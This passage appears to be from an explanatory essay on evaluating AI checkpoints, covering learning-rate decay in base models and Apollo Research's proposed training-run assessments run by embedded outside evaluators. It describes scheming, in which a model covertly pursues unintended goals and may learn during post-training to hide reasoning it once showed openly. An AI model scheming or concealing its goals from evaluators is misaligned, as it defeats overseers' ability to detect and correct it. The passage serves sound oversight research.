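Testing a base model after decay is useful even though post-training will change it further. A developer who documents the risks of a reinforcement learning run before it starts needs to know what the base model can already do. If post-training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, a decayed base model's occasional successes over many attempts are a useful warning of what the later model will do consistently. If post-training adds entirely new abilities, the forecast will be too low, but a forecast from an undecayed checkpoint will usually be lower still because it misses the gains from both decay and post-training. Testing the decayed base model also matters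 when a developer releases its weights, as the OLMo and LLM-jp teams do, because outsiders can then do the post-training themselves.

With learning-rate decay, an intermediate checkpoint makes the model look less capable than it will be, but checkpoints from post-training raise a different problem. In 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed that outside evaluators carry out "training-run assessments" of this stage. It is concerned about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model might reason openly about such goals partway through post-training and later learn to hide them, so evaluators could find evidence in an intermediate checkpoint that they would miss in the final one.

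In the simplest version of Apollo's proposal, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on intermediate checkpoints and returns the transcripts. With more access, the evaluator could question the checkpoints directly, inspect the training data and reward signals, or review how the developer responded to warning signs. The evaluation can run alongside training, so it needn't delay a release. The case for the proposal depends on scheming being easier to detect during post-training than afterwards, which Apollo thinks is likely but far from certain.

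Outside evaluators now have some of the necessary access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo among four outside groups that would work inside the company, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could extend their work to pretraining with little extra effort. For each checkpoint, they would need to know the learning rate when it was saved and the data planned for the rest of the run. If the rate was still high, they could ask for a merge or a decayed branch.
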